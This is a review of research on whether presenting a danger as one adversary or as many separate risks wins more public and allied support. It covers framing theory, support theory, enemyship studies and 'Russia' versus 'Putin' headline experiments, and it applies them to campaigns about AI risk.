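# Presenting a danger as one enemy or as many risks, and the effect on public and allied support

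## What it means to present a danger as one threat or as many

People who warn of a danger can describe it as one threat with a single source, or as several risks with different causes and remedies. This choice comes up in foreign policy, public health, climate campaigns and arguments about technology. In 1947, for example, President Harry Truman sought aid for Greece and Turkey by warning of communism worldwide. Political scientists and psychologists have since run experiments on such descriptions, and historians have traced how publics and allied governments responded to them. Few of these researchers set out to compare one threat with many, so their results usually provide only indirect evidence.

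Current warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) take both forms. One speaker says that AI is coming for us, while another lists job losses, fraud, chatbot companions that are unsafe for children, cyberattacks, and a loss of human control over very capable systems. American voters already use both versions. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress describes meeting parents who asked how to protect their children from addiction and their own ageing parents from scams, and a 73-year-old watermelon grower who thought "rogue bots" might kill everyone.

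### Frames, and three meanings of "unified"

Both speakers are framing the issue. According to a widely used definition in *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or what the remedy should be. His example was the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists using it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. Entman argued that omissions matter too, because most people do not supply a cause or remedy that a text leaves out.

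Unified framing describes a danger as one adversary, or as one threat with a single source. Fragmented framing describes it as several distinct risks with different causes, victims and remedies. Linked framing keeps the harms distinct but gives them one common cause or remedy, as in "A few companies are racing each other, and that race is why your job, your savings and your children are at risk." Any of these framings can be honest. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, defines threat inflation as knowingly exaggerating a danger to persuade, and a speaker can do that with a list of risks as easily as with a single enemy.

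The word "unified" covers three separate choices. A speaker can name one agent or several, one category of harm or several, and one demand or several. These choices roughly match the cause, problem and remedy in Entman's definition, and public statements about AI combine them in almost every way.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence about a single harm. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but names no culprit and asks for no specific measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, uses a linked framing. Its preamble lists harms ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and possible extinction, and ties them all to the "many leading AI companies" that aim to build systems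 far beyond human ability. It makes one demand, that developing such systems be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The same prohibition appears in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as one of 33 principles, alongside labels for AI-generated content, off-switches, data rights and criminal penalties for some executives. The declaration presents a unified story, in which companies run a "race to replace" people at work, in care and in government, but its demands are fragmented. The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations, likewise blames "a handful of corporations" but divides its work into five streams.

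*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, presents a message that is fragmented in every respect. It describes a wide set of actors, including states, firms and terrorist groups, separates accidents from misuse and from loss of control, and argues that no "single intervention" will manage the resulting risks. It also advises policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a measure which actor they have in mind and which kind of risk worries them most, two questions that the message "AI is coming for us" leaves open.

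A finding that a unified message worked better is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies what was unified. For example, a campaigner who learns that voters respond to a single culprit still does not know whether to propose one bill or several.

### What a message can succeed at

Six outcomes recur in this field, and researchers often report one as though it represented the rest. Concern is how worried people are, or how likely they think a harm is. Salience is how important they consider the issue relative to other issues (Entman uses the word differently, for how noticeable a piece of information is). Policy support is approval of a specific measure. Mobilisation is action, such as signing, donating, protesting or contacting a representative. Coalition breadth is how many different kinds of domestic groups stay behind a cause. Allied support is support from allied countries,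 where the government and the public may disagree.

Many more voters are concerned about AI than treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A message that raised the 27% to 40% might leave the 6% unchanged, and legislators who watch what decides votes would have little reason to notice.

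Concern does not reliably predict policy support either. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They preferred to slow it down, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A frightening message could increase the worry without changing the belief about China, and policy preferences would then stay much the same.

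Action is harder still to obtain. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a March 2026 protest outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Climate research provides better evidence. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes for each. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Provoking negative emotions raised willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12.1%. None of the 11 increased the fourth outcome, the number of trees that participants earned through a tedious number-checking task, and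 these three appeared to reduce it. Tiredness or lack of time probably explains part of the reduction, since the interventions that lowered tree planting also took longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 had a positive effect, but none of these three did.

Average support can also rise while a coalition narrows. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of those who backed Republicans. A message that worked only on Democrats would raise the national figure and widen that gap. A long list of demands can bring different groups together. The signers of the Pro-Human declaration include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who served Barack Obama and Joe Biden. But the Tech Institute of the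 AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached eight policies of its own, beginning with labour rights. A single demand can also unite different groups. Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton all joined the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

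Describing a threat in a way that wins support at home can lose support abroad. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the administration of George W. Bush described the enemy as "terror" rather than al-Qaeda alone. In Rosenberg's account, this made it easier for Congress to authorise force in 2001 and again in 2002. But the NATO partners who had supported the United States after the attacks resisted when Bush sought their backing for the invasion of Iraq.

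### Why most comparisons do not isolate unity

Suppose a researcher tells half of a sample that AI could end humanity, gives the other half a list of job losses, fraud and unsafe chatbots, and finds that the list wins more support for regulation. The result may have nothing to do with presenting the danger as one threat or as many, because the extinction message is also more abstract, more distant in time, more frightening and less widely believed. In an October 2026 poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that distance and fear also have effects of their own in the case of climate change. A slogan such as "AI is coming for us" also presents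 a technology as a being with intentions. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), more research is needed on how much that matters by itself.

Some framing experiments avoid this problem by giving the same information in different words. In a famous one by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts, 72% of participants chose a health programme when told it would save 200 out of 600 people, but only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. By contrast, a slogan about one enemy and a list of five harms give people different information.

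*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) named the general problem. An experiment has information equivalence when changing one feature of a description does not change participants' beliefs about background features. Experiments often lack it. Participants who read that a country is "a democracy" also become more inclined to place it in Europe, so a researcher trying to measure reactions to democracy is partly measuring reactions to Europe. Only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments reviewed in the paper showed any sign that the researchers were aware of the issue. Asking participants to think abstractly did not help. Specifying the background details did, but only for those details and others closely tied to them.

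A cleaner test of unity would vary it separately from a feature that usually accompanies it. The design below uses distance in time as that feature. Everyone reads about the same five harms, in the same order, at the same length and with the same number of victims. Only the date and one sentence about the cause change.

| | The harms are happening now | The harms will come in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
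| "One race between a few companies lies behind all five." | A | B |
| "Each of the five has a different cause." | C | D |

Let each letter stand for average support for a policy in that group. The effect of unity is the average of the two vertical differences, ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]. If A − C is much larger than B − D, unity helps mainly when the danger is near. Many published comparisons resemble B against C, a remote single threat against a list of present harms, and that difference splits into two parts:

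B − C = (B − D) + (D − C)

The first bracket is the effect of unity, and the second is the effect of distance. In a hypothetical case where unity adds 4 points and distance subtracts 7, a researcher with only groups B and C would see a loss of 3 and conclude that unified framing backfires. A fifth group that reads something unrelated would show whether any version works better than not mentioning the danger.

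Strictly speaking, the top row is linked framing, because readers still see the five harms. This is hard to avoid, since cutting the list would change the content as well as the unity. The same layout can test a single demand by comparing one bill in five parts with five bills that have the same text. It can also test a single agent if the researcher names one company in one version and five in the other.

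The researcher should then check that the rows differ only as intended, by asking participants when the harms will occur and how many people they will hurt. The answers should match between the top row and the bottom. A single culprit may well frighten people more than five separate causes do, and in that case fear is part of how unity works rather than contamination. For this reason Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking beliefs that the feature under study would not change. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes a way to test whether the effect works through fear or some other intermediate step, which is to add a further factor that supplies or withholds information about that step.

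### What each kind of evidence can show

The two-by-two is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then compare their answers. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, random assignment means that differences between the groups reflect the texts plus some random noise. Such experiments provide the best available evidence on cause. But people usually answer minutes after a single reading, without having heard an opponent reply, and stating an opinion takes little effort. To measure action, researchers have to build a real task into the study, as Vlasceanu and colleagues did with the trees.

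In a ranking exercise, people put issues or messages in order. This shows which of the listed items they prefer and forces a choice that ordinary rating questions let them avoid. Pew's respondents could rate all 16 issues very important, and 44% gave AI that rating. Jain's figure of 6% came from a question that let respondents pick only two. But a message can rank first without changing anyone's mind, because the exercise doesn't test it against hearing no message, and people are not always good judges of what would persuade them.

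A focus group is a guided discussion among a small number of people. It helps researchers learn which words participants use, what they find implausible and which objections a survey designer did not foresee. It cannot show how common a view is, and Entman warned that one participant can lead the rest.

Historical cases are the only one of these methods that shows governments making high-stakes decisions, so most of what scholars know about allies comes from them. Their weakness is that the arguments for action change along with the events. NATO partners backed the United States in 2001, after an attack on its soil, but resisted its later proposal to invade Iraq. They were responding to different events as well as different American arguments.

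## Psychological reasons for expecting either framing to work

Few researchers have varied only whether a danger is presented as one enemy or as many risks, so much of the case for either framing rests on general findings about how people judge agents and risks. Work on groups, enemies and wrongdoers suggests that presenting one adversary should work better, because it gives people someone to blame. But a list of risks should work better according to research on probability, because each harm listed reminds people of another way things could go wrong. Participants in these experiments judged things like election fraud, accounting firms, hospital patients and a child's pets, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

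### A group seen as one agent

Perceived unity is how far people see a group as a single thing with shared aims. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term "entitativity" for it in 1958. Strangers at a bus stop have very little of it and an army has a great deal.

Someone who sees a group as a single thing can judge it much as they would judge a person. For example, an observer who thinks of five AI companies separately may attribute an unsafe chatbot to carelessness at one firm and a round of layoffs to competition at another, while an observer who thinks of them as one agent is more likely to see both as parts of a plan. The agent also seems more capable, since the observer credits it with the money and skill of all five firms and assumes that they will work together. It is easier to blame too, because nobody has to work out which firm knew what. If this reasoning is right, a unified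 framing should make a danger seem more deliberate and more serious, and make people more eager to punish.

The size of the effect, and even its direction, probably depends on what the audience already thinks of the group. Perceived unity seems to amplify an existing opinion, as two experiments in *The Perception of the Other in International Relations* (2003) showed for American views of the European Union. A voter who distrusts AI companies would find them more menacing when a campaigner describes them as one bloc, while a voter who admires them might feel reassured. Describing them this way would suit a campaign aimed at people who already agree with it, but it could shrink a coalition that needs both kinds of voter.

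A collective noun may not be enough to make a group seem like an agent, and could even make it seem less like one. Garinther (2021), in *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, reviews research on how much "mind" people attribute to others. Psychologists divide mind into experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or pride, and agency, the capacity to act and exercise control. They associate experience with sympathy and help, and agency with blame and punishment. In 2017 Cooley and colleagues found that people attribute less mind to groups than to individuals on average, and less to "a group of people" than to "people in a group".

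Garinther repeated two of these experiments with university students and got largely the same results. The students attributed more agency and experience to "15 individuals who work for a small accounting company" than to "a small accounting company comprised of 15 people". When Garinther replaced the accountants with refugees, the wording did not affect perceived agency, motivation to help or donations.

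People don't usually think of accountants or refugees as adversaries, and a small firm with no stated purpose gives them little reason to imagine a plan. The result still matters for campaigners who say "Big Tech" or "the AI industry" and expect the audience to picture a scheming agent. If the finding carries over, they would do better to describe the people who run the companies and what they are trying to do together.

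### Enemies and the sense of control

Having an enemy may also meet a psychological need. In 1969 the anthropologist Ernest Becker proposed that people find it less frightening to focus their fears on one strong enemy than to accept that much of their well-being is beyond their control. They can at least hope to understand and defeat an enemy. Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010), in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, predicted from this idea that people who feel they are losing control will exaggerate their enemies' influence, and tested the prediction in four studies.

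Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes two experiments, one of them at the University of Kansas during the 2008 presidential campaign. Half of the students first considered whether they had control over serious matters, such as exposure to disease or their job prospects. The other half considered trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. The students who had thought about serious matters then believed more strongly than the others that opponents of their preferred candidate, Barack Obama or John McCain, were tampering with voting machines.

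In the other study, students read that the government was either coping well with the recession and crime or failing at both. They then judged whether a friend, an enemy or chance was the most likely cause of each of several hypothetical events. Those who had read about a failing government were more likely to blame a personal enemy for bad events, while those who had read about a competent one appeared to play down their enemies' influence. According to Daniel Sullivan, people who saw society as orderly tended to respond to a loss of control by putting more faith in the government.

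In a third study, a reminder of outside hazards led people who generally feel little control over their lives to attribute more influence to a personal enemy. It had no such effect on people who feel more in control.

These results suggest that a unified framing will appeal most to people who feel they have little control over events and doubt that the authorities can help. Many people who worry about AI may fit that description. But this creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a new law, because portraying the government as helpless may make the enemy seem more threatening and also weaken people's faith in the regulator that the law would create. It could be better to portray the government as competent, which may increase trust in regulation even if it makes the enemy seem less threatening.

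The remaining study further complicates the case for naming an enemy. Sullivan and colleagues threatened people's sense of control, and those who then thought about an enemy of uncertain power perceived less risk from the outside world and felt more in control of their own lives. If an AI message works in the same way, people may embrace it because it is comforting, and come away less worried about hazards unrelated to the enemy. The study did not measure whether they would also be readier to sign a petition or back a bill.

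Most of the evidence also comes from studies that threatened people's sense of control and then measured their beliefs about enemies, whereas a campaign works in the opposite direction, presenting an enemy in the hope of producing concern. Motro and Sullivan's *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* later extended the theory by proposing that anger at the enemy combines with anxiety about the threat to affect how much control people feel. It is not an independent replication, because one of the original researchers co-wrote it.

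### Punishing a wrongdoer who has been identified

If anger is part of the mechanism, pointing at somebody in particular should help. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested this with a game played for money. Each player could keep money or share it with the group, to everyone's benefit. Players who had shared could then spend some of their own money to reduce the payout of a player who had not. They punished more harshly when the researchers had identified that player, even though this told them nothing meaningful about the person. Differences in reported anger accounted for the effect. Small and Loewenstein concluded that identifying a person strengthens emotional reactions in general, including both pity for victims and anger at wrongdoers.

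Other researchers have found the opposite. Blanke and Twardawski review the conflicting studies in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. In 2009, Baron and Ritov expected participants to punish identified offenders more harshly, but the participants wanted to punish them less. In later experiments, people were also more lenient towards identified offenders who had littered or broken a contract, and viewed identified people accused of sexual harassment more favourably.

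Blanke and Twardawski suspect that whether people punish an identified offender more harshly than an anonymous one depends on who is punishing. Small and Loewenstein's punishers had lost money because of the wrongdoer, while the participants in most of the conflicting studies were bystanders. A bystander who learns something about an offender may begin to see the offence from the offender's side. Tehila Kogut's 2011 experiments fit this explanation. Participants who imagined themselves as the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more than an anonymous one, but those given no perspective wanted to punish an identified offender less. Blanke and Twardawski planned an experiment on pickpocketing to compare victims with bystanders directly.

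Identifying someone only in writing may also have no effect on bystanders. In *Of Facts and Faces*, Seubert, Micheli and Böckler-Raettig ran four preregistered experiments in which 436 bystanders could spend their own resources to punish an offender or compensate a victim. In the third experiment, a name and a personal fact about the offender or the victim made no difference to what the bystanders did.

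The research that Small and Loewenstein were extending is now in doubt as well. It described the "identifiable victim effect", the claim that people give more to a specific victim than to an anonymous one. Blanke and Twardawski cite a 2024 reanalysis by Maier and colleagues, who found signs that journals had favoured positive results and strong evidence that there is no effect on average. Several attempts to replicate the effect have also failed.

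So naming a culprit should work best on people who feel that the culprit has harmed them, such as illustrators who have lost commissions to image generators. It might do little for people who are only following the news, or even make them more forgiving. Naming culprits also doesn't require a single adversary, since a speaker can name five executives as easily as one. Blanke and Twardawski treat identification as separate from the question of whether one individual provokes a stronger reaction than a group. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of being specific than about the effect of presenting a single enemy.

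### How a list can make a danger seem likelier

Being specific is also the main advantage of a list. According to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than an alternative B is A's share of the total support:

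P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Now suppose that A is a general description, such as "death from a natural cause", and that A₁ and A₂ are more specific descriptions that together cover exactly the same cases. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out what the theory assumes about them:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that "unpacking" a general description into its parts increases its support or leaves it unchanged. The second means that judging each part separately increases their total support further or leaves it unchanged. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity. In one experiment, people judged that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

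The formula shows why separate judgements can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that exactly one of four outcomes will occur, and that each has a support of 1 when considered by name. A person judging the first outcome compares it with "everything else". If lumping the other three together cuts their combined support from 3 to 2, the judged probability of the first is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, when it should be 25%. If people judge the other three outcomes in the same way, the four probabilities add up to 133%.

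Experts make this mistake too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four prognoses. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later but within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer, which add up to 164%. When the researchers divided the possibilities into two, survival and death in hospital, medical students' answers added up to 99%, so a simple tendency to exaggerate whatever the question mentions cannot explain the result.

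Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the effect of unpacking to memory and attention. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make those they already had in mind more prominent. In another of their experiments, doctors at Stanford considered the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors given a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above" assigned a probability of 50% to "none of the above". Those whose list included three more diagnoses assigned a combined 69% to those three and "none of the above".

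This suggests that people will consider serious harm from AI more likely after reading about fraud, job losses and cyberattacks than after reading only that AI is dangerous. The effect should be largest for harms that had not occurred to them. In the Stanford experiment, the longer list also lowered the estimated probability of gastroenteritis, one of the original diagnoses, from 31% to 16%. That was because the patient could have only one condition. AI could cause both fraud and job losses, so adding one to a list need not make the other seem less likely.

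A list can affect decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students in Toronto. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other conditions. This result is the closest of these to policy support, because the students recommended an action. But the four other conditions included bleeding and infection inside the skull, for which a doctor would want a scan. The longer list was also more alarming, so the experiment does not show that length helps by itself.

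The best-known example of unpacking comes from insurance. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against any cause, although the latter includes terrorism. People would also pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering hospitalisation "for any reason". Researchers often cite both results as evidence for support theory, but the two results support different campaign strategies. The hospital policy named two broad causes, so it resembles a short list of risks. The flight policy named one frightening cause that involves an enemy, and people would pay more for it than for a policy that vaguely covered everything, so this result arguably supports unified framing.

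### When examples make a danger seem less likely

The unpacking effect is less dependable than the early experiments suggested. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied whether the examples in a description were typical of the category. Typical examples had no effect on judged probability, and atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", even though the two phrases cover the same deaths.

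Their explanation is that people interpret a general category narrowly. Someone who hears "a disease" thinks of typical fatal diseases, such as cancer. Someone who hears about pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis thinks mainly about those three, which partly replace cancer. Under support theory, they would be considered in addition to cancer. If the replacements seem less likely to kill, the judged probability falls. By the same explanation, an atypical example can raise the judged probability if it has more support than whatever it replaces.

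*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports an earlier experiment that measured the size of the effect in 162 British and American students. One description concerned Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others judged the same description with a typical example added ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the descriptions, the average judgement was 56.2 without an example, 57.3 with a typical example and 44.6 with an atypical one. Other students memorised the examples beforehand but judged the general description, and their averages stayed at about 55, so an atypical example lowered the average only when it was part of the description being judged.

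Hadjichristidis and colleagues had also failed consistently to find the increase that support theory predicts, even with typical examples. They pointed out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it three times in a 1997 paper and observed it only twice. In one of those two cases, people thought that a criminal trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", probably because many had forgotten about hung juries. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, even found conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100%. But researchers have found the original effect in judgements about financial audits and product failures as well as trials and medicine. Unpacking seems to increase probability judgements only under some conditions, most clearly when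 it reminds people of something plausible that they had overlooked.

The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked Italians how likely it was that a businessman would visit a European city in the next month. Some read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 people, participants gave higher probabilities overall to descriptions with diverse examples. In the pilot, the average for descriptions with no examples fell between the other two, so listing similar items may make an event seem less likely than listing none. By this logic, a list of phishing, identity theft and fake invoices would make a danger seem less likely than a list of identity theft, job losses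 and attacks on hospitals.

It is less clear what counts as a typical danger of AI. In the October 2026 poll, far fewer Americans saw a high risk of human extinction than of hacking, so extinction probably has much less support in people's minds. If readers interpret lists narrowly, a campaigner who adds extinction to a list headed by hacking could lower their estimate of the chance that AI does serious harm.

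### Adding harms or averaging them

Lists can affect how bad a danger seems as well as how likely it seems. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (2017), Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar compared people who learned only about a drug's serious side effects with people who also learned about some minor ones. The second group had more reasons to avoid the drug but judged it less dangerous. Sivanathan and Kakkar call this argument dilution, because the weak points dilute the strong ones.

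Dilution makes sense if people average the seriousness of the items on a list. Suppose an audience rates three harms from AI at 9, 7 and 2 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. A campaigner can mention only the worst, the worst two or all three.

| Harms in the message | Score if people add | Score if people average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 and 7 | 16 | 8 |
| 9, 7 and 2 | 18 | 6 |

If people add, the third harm raises the score from 16 to 18. If they average, it lowers the score from 8 to 6. More generally, when a message already contains n harms with an average of m, adding a harm rated x changes the average to:

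m + (x − m)/(n + 1)

With the numbers above, the new average is 8 + (2 − 8)/3 = 6. Adding a harm lowers the average if it is rated below the existing average, but raises the total as long as it is rated above zero. Both measures rise when the new harm is rated above the existing average. Replacing the 2 with another 9, for example, gives a total of 25 and an average of about 8.3, both higher than with only two harms.

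If people add up the harms they hear about, the longest list should therefore be the most persuasive, whereas if they average them, it is better to name only the worst. For AI, the worst harm is presumably human extinction, although people may avoid a message that makes them think about death. Averaging favours naming one category of harm, but it doesn't require blaming one culprit. A speaker could blame a dozen companies and governments for the same catastrophe without making the message less effective.

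Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggested that people may add when they are thinking about frequencies or counting up reasons, and average when they are judging how well something fits an impression. They cite a study in which people read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman. The description "Linda is a journalist" received more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", which is a logical error because the second is true whenever the first is. Averaging can produce this error because a realtor fits the impression of Linda poorly, whereas adding cannot. The effect disappeared when people judged the probability that a randomly selected American was a journalist, a question that encourages thinking about frequencies.

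If they are right, the same list could succeed on one survey question and fail on another. "How likely is it that AI will seriously harm someone you know?" prompts people to count the ways it could happen, so listing more harms should raise the answer. "How dangerous is AI?" asks for an overall impression, which a trivial harm could lower. Extinction might do the opposite, lowering the first answer and raising the second, since people rate it as very serious but not very likely.

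This also creates a possible problem for linked framing. A list of harms with one common culprit reminds people of what could go wrong and gives them someone to blame, but it may also encourage them to form an impression of the culprit. If people form impressions by averaging, a weak item would reduce support more in this kind of list than in a list of unrelated harms. A researcher could test this by adding a sixth, minor harm to every version in the two-by-two design described earlier and seeing whether support drops more when all the harms are attributed to one race between companies.

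## Experiments on how unified an adversary appears

Political scientists have come closest to varying only how unified an adversary appears in experiments on hostile foreign states. A speaker can attribute the same war to a whole country or to one leader within it, and the change may take only a word. These experiments are better evidence about threatening adversaries than research on accounting firms is. But a hostile state has a government and a population, which many other dangers lack.

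### Speaking of a country as one actor

In *Framing States*, Altier and Kane (2023) studied talk of a state as though it were a person, which they call unitary actor framing. They found it in 64% of politicians' mentions of American adversaries in State of the Union addresses and presidential debates from 1990 to 2018. Both parties used it most of the time. Joe Biden used both this framing and the alternative when speaking about Ukraine. In February 2022 he said that "President Putin" had chosen war, but that September he accused "Russia" of trying to redraw its neighbour's borders.

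Altier and Kane expected that describing an adversary as a single actor would make it seem more unified. If a country seems unified, its people seem to share responsibility for what their government does, and measures that hurt all of them may seem fairer. In three survey experiments with several thousand American adults, some participants read about an adversary described as a single actor, and others read about one described as more divided. The first group was significantly more willing to support broad economic sanctions and military strikes that would harm ordinary citizens. Altier and Kane describe the effect as consistent and sizeable.

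Research on collective punishment has produced similar results. People generally prefer punishing one wrongdoer to punishing a whole group for what a few members did, but in two experiments this preference weakened or disappeared when the group was highly unified.

Altier and Kane provide some of the most direct evidence that presenting an adversary as unified can increase policy support. However, they compared unity with explicit disunity, and someone who reads that a country is divided also learns that many of its people may oppose the government. That is a good reason not to bomb them, separate from any general effect of unity. Readers may also assume that a country is united unless they hear otherwise, since politicians usually talk that way. If so, the experiments mainly show that mentioning divisions reduces support for harsh measures. A campaigner would then gain little by stressing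 unity, but could lose support by mentioning divisions.

The measures in these experiments were also indiscriminate, and perceived unity should matter most for such measures. Someone who blames all Russians has a reason to favour sanctions on the whole economy, but not necessarily freezing the bank accounts of a few officials. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a broad sanction is probably a rule that binds every company, including the careful ones. Talking about "the AI industry" as one actor might therefore raise support for a general moratorium more than for a law that penalises the worst offender. This is only a guess, because participants in these experiments didn't judge either kind of AI measure.

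### "Russia invades" or "Putin invades"

In *The Nation or The Leader?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change in wording. In five studies run in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they compared news that named a country with news that named its leader. The main outcome was how people felt about the country's population.

The first study used Twitter posts from ten accounts of major news outlets, including the New York Times, Fox News and the BBC. In the first three months of the war, these accounts published 876 relevant posts that mentioned Russia but not Putin, and 85 that mentioned Putin but not Russia. The posts received 149,099 replies. Of the replies to posts about Russia, 1.34% were negative about Russians, compared with 0.69% for posts about Putin.

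So the rate almost doubled but remained very low, and the wording may not have caused the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who replied to the posts about Russia may have disliked Russians more to begin with, or that those posts may have contained worse news about them. The measure was also crude, because a program classified replies as negative mainly by looking up their words. One of the paper's examples, "We're okay with racism as long as it's against Russians", looks more like a complaint about prejudice than an expression of it.

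The second study was an experiment in which Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 301 Americans to read six headlines about "Russia" or the same six with "Putin" in its place, such as "Russia invades Ukraine" and "Putin invades Ukraine". Participants then rated their impression of the Russian people from −4 to +4. The average was −2.17 after the headlines about Russia and −1.60 after those about Putin. The difference of 0.57 equals 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27), where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers varied. Researchers usually consider an effect of that size small, although it came from changing one word in each headline.

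In a third study, Wang and colleagues asked 300 people in China for their impressions of Americans and Russians before and after showing them a headline. The headline, adapted from an official Chinese social media account, accused either "the US" or "Biden" of pouring fuel on the fire by sending military aid to Ukraine. Impressions of Americans fell by 1.35 points on the nine-point scale when the headline blamed the US, and by 1.06 when it blamed Biden. Impressions of Russians did not change significantly. These results make it less likely that the effect depends on something peculiar to Western views of Russia, but most of the drop in impressions of Americans occurred even when the headline blamed Biden.

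The last two studies looked at when the effect disappears. In the fourth, 451 people, mostly from wealthy countries, judged whether headlines were true before giving their impression of Russians. Those who saw only the "Russia" headlines rated them about as truthful as others rated the "Putin" headlines, with averages of 7.22 and 7.16 out of 9. But people who saw both versions side by side thought the ones naming Putin were closer to the truth. They viewed Russians about as favorably as people who had seen only the "Putin" headlines, and more favorably than people who had seen only the "Russia" headlines.

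In the fifth study, Wang and colleagues varied both the headlines and the order of the questions. Some of the 602 participants gave their impression of Russians first, and others began with Putin. The table shows the average impression of Russians, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Headlines | Asked about Russians first | Asked about Putin first |
|---|---|---|
| "Russia" | −1.75 | −0.41 |
| "Putin" | −0.93 | −0.18 |

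When the question about Russians came first, naming Putin instead of Russia in the headlines improved readers' impression of Russians by 0.82 points. When the question about Putin came first, the difference was 0.23 points and not statistically significant. Among people who read about "Russia", answering the question about Putin first improved their impression of Russians by 1.34 points, more than changing the headlines did.

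Wang and colleagues think that readers usually take a headline at face value, even if they believe the leader is responsible, and that prompting them to separate the leader from the people reminds them of this belief. If they are right, the effect may disappear in a public debate. A campaigner who blames "the AI industry" will face opponents who ask which companies did what, and that question might be enough to make the audience distinguish between the companies.

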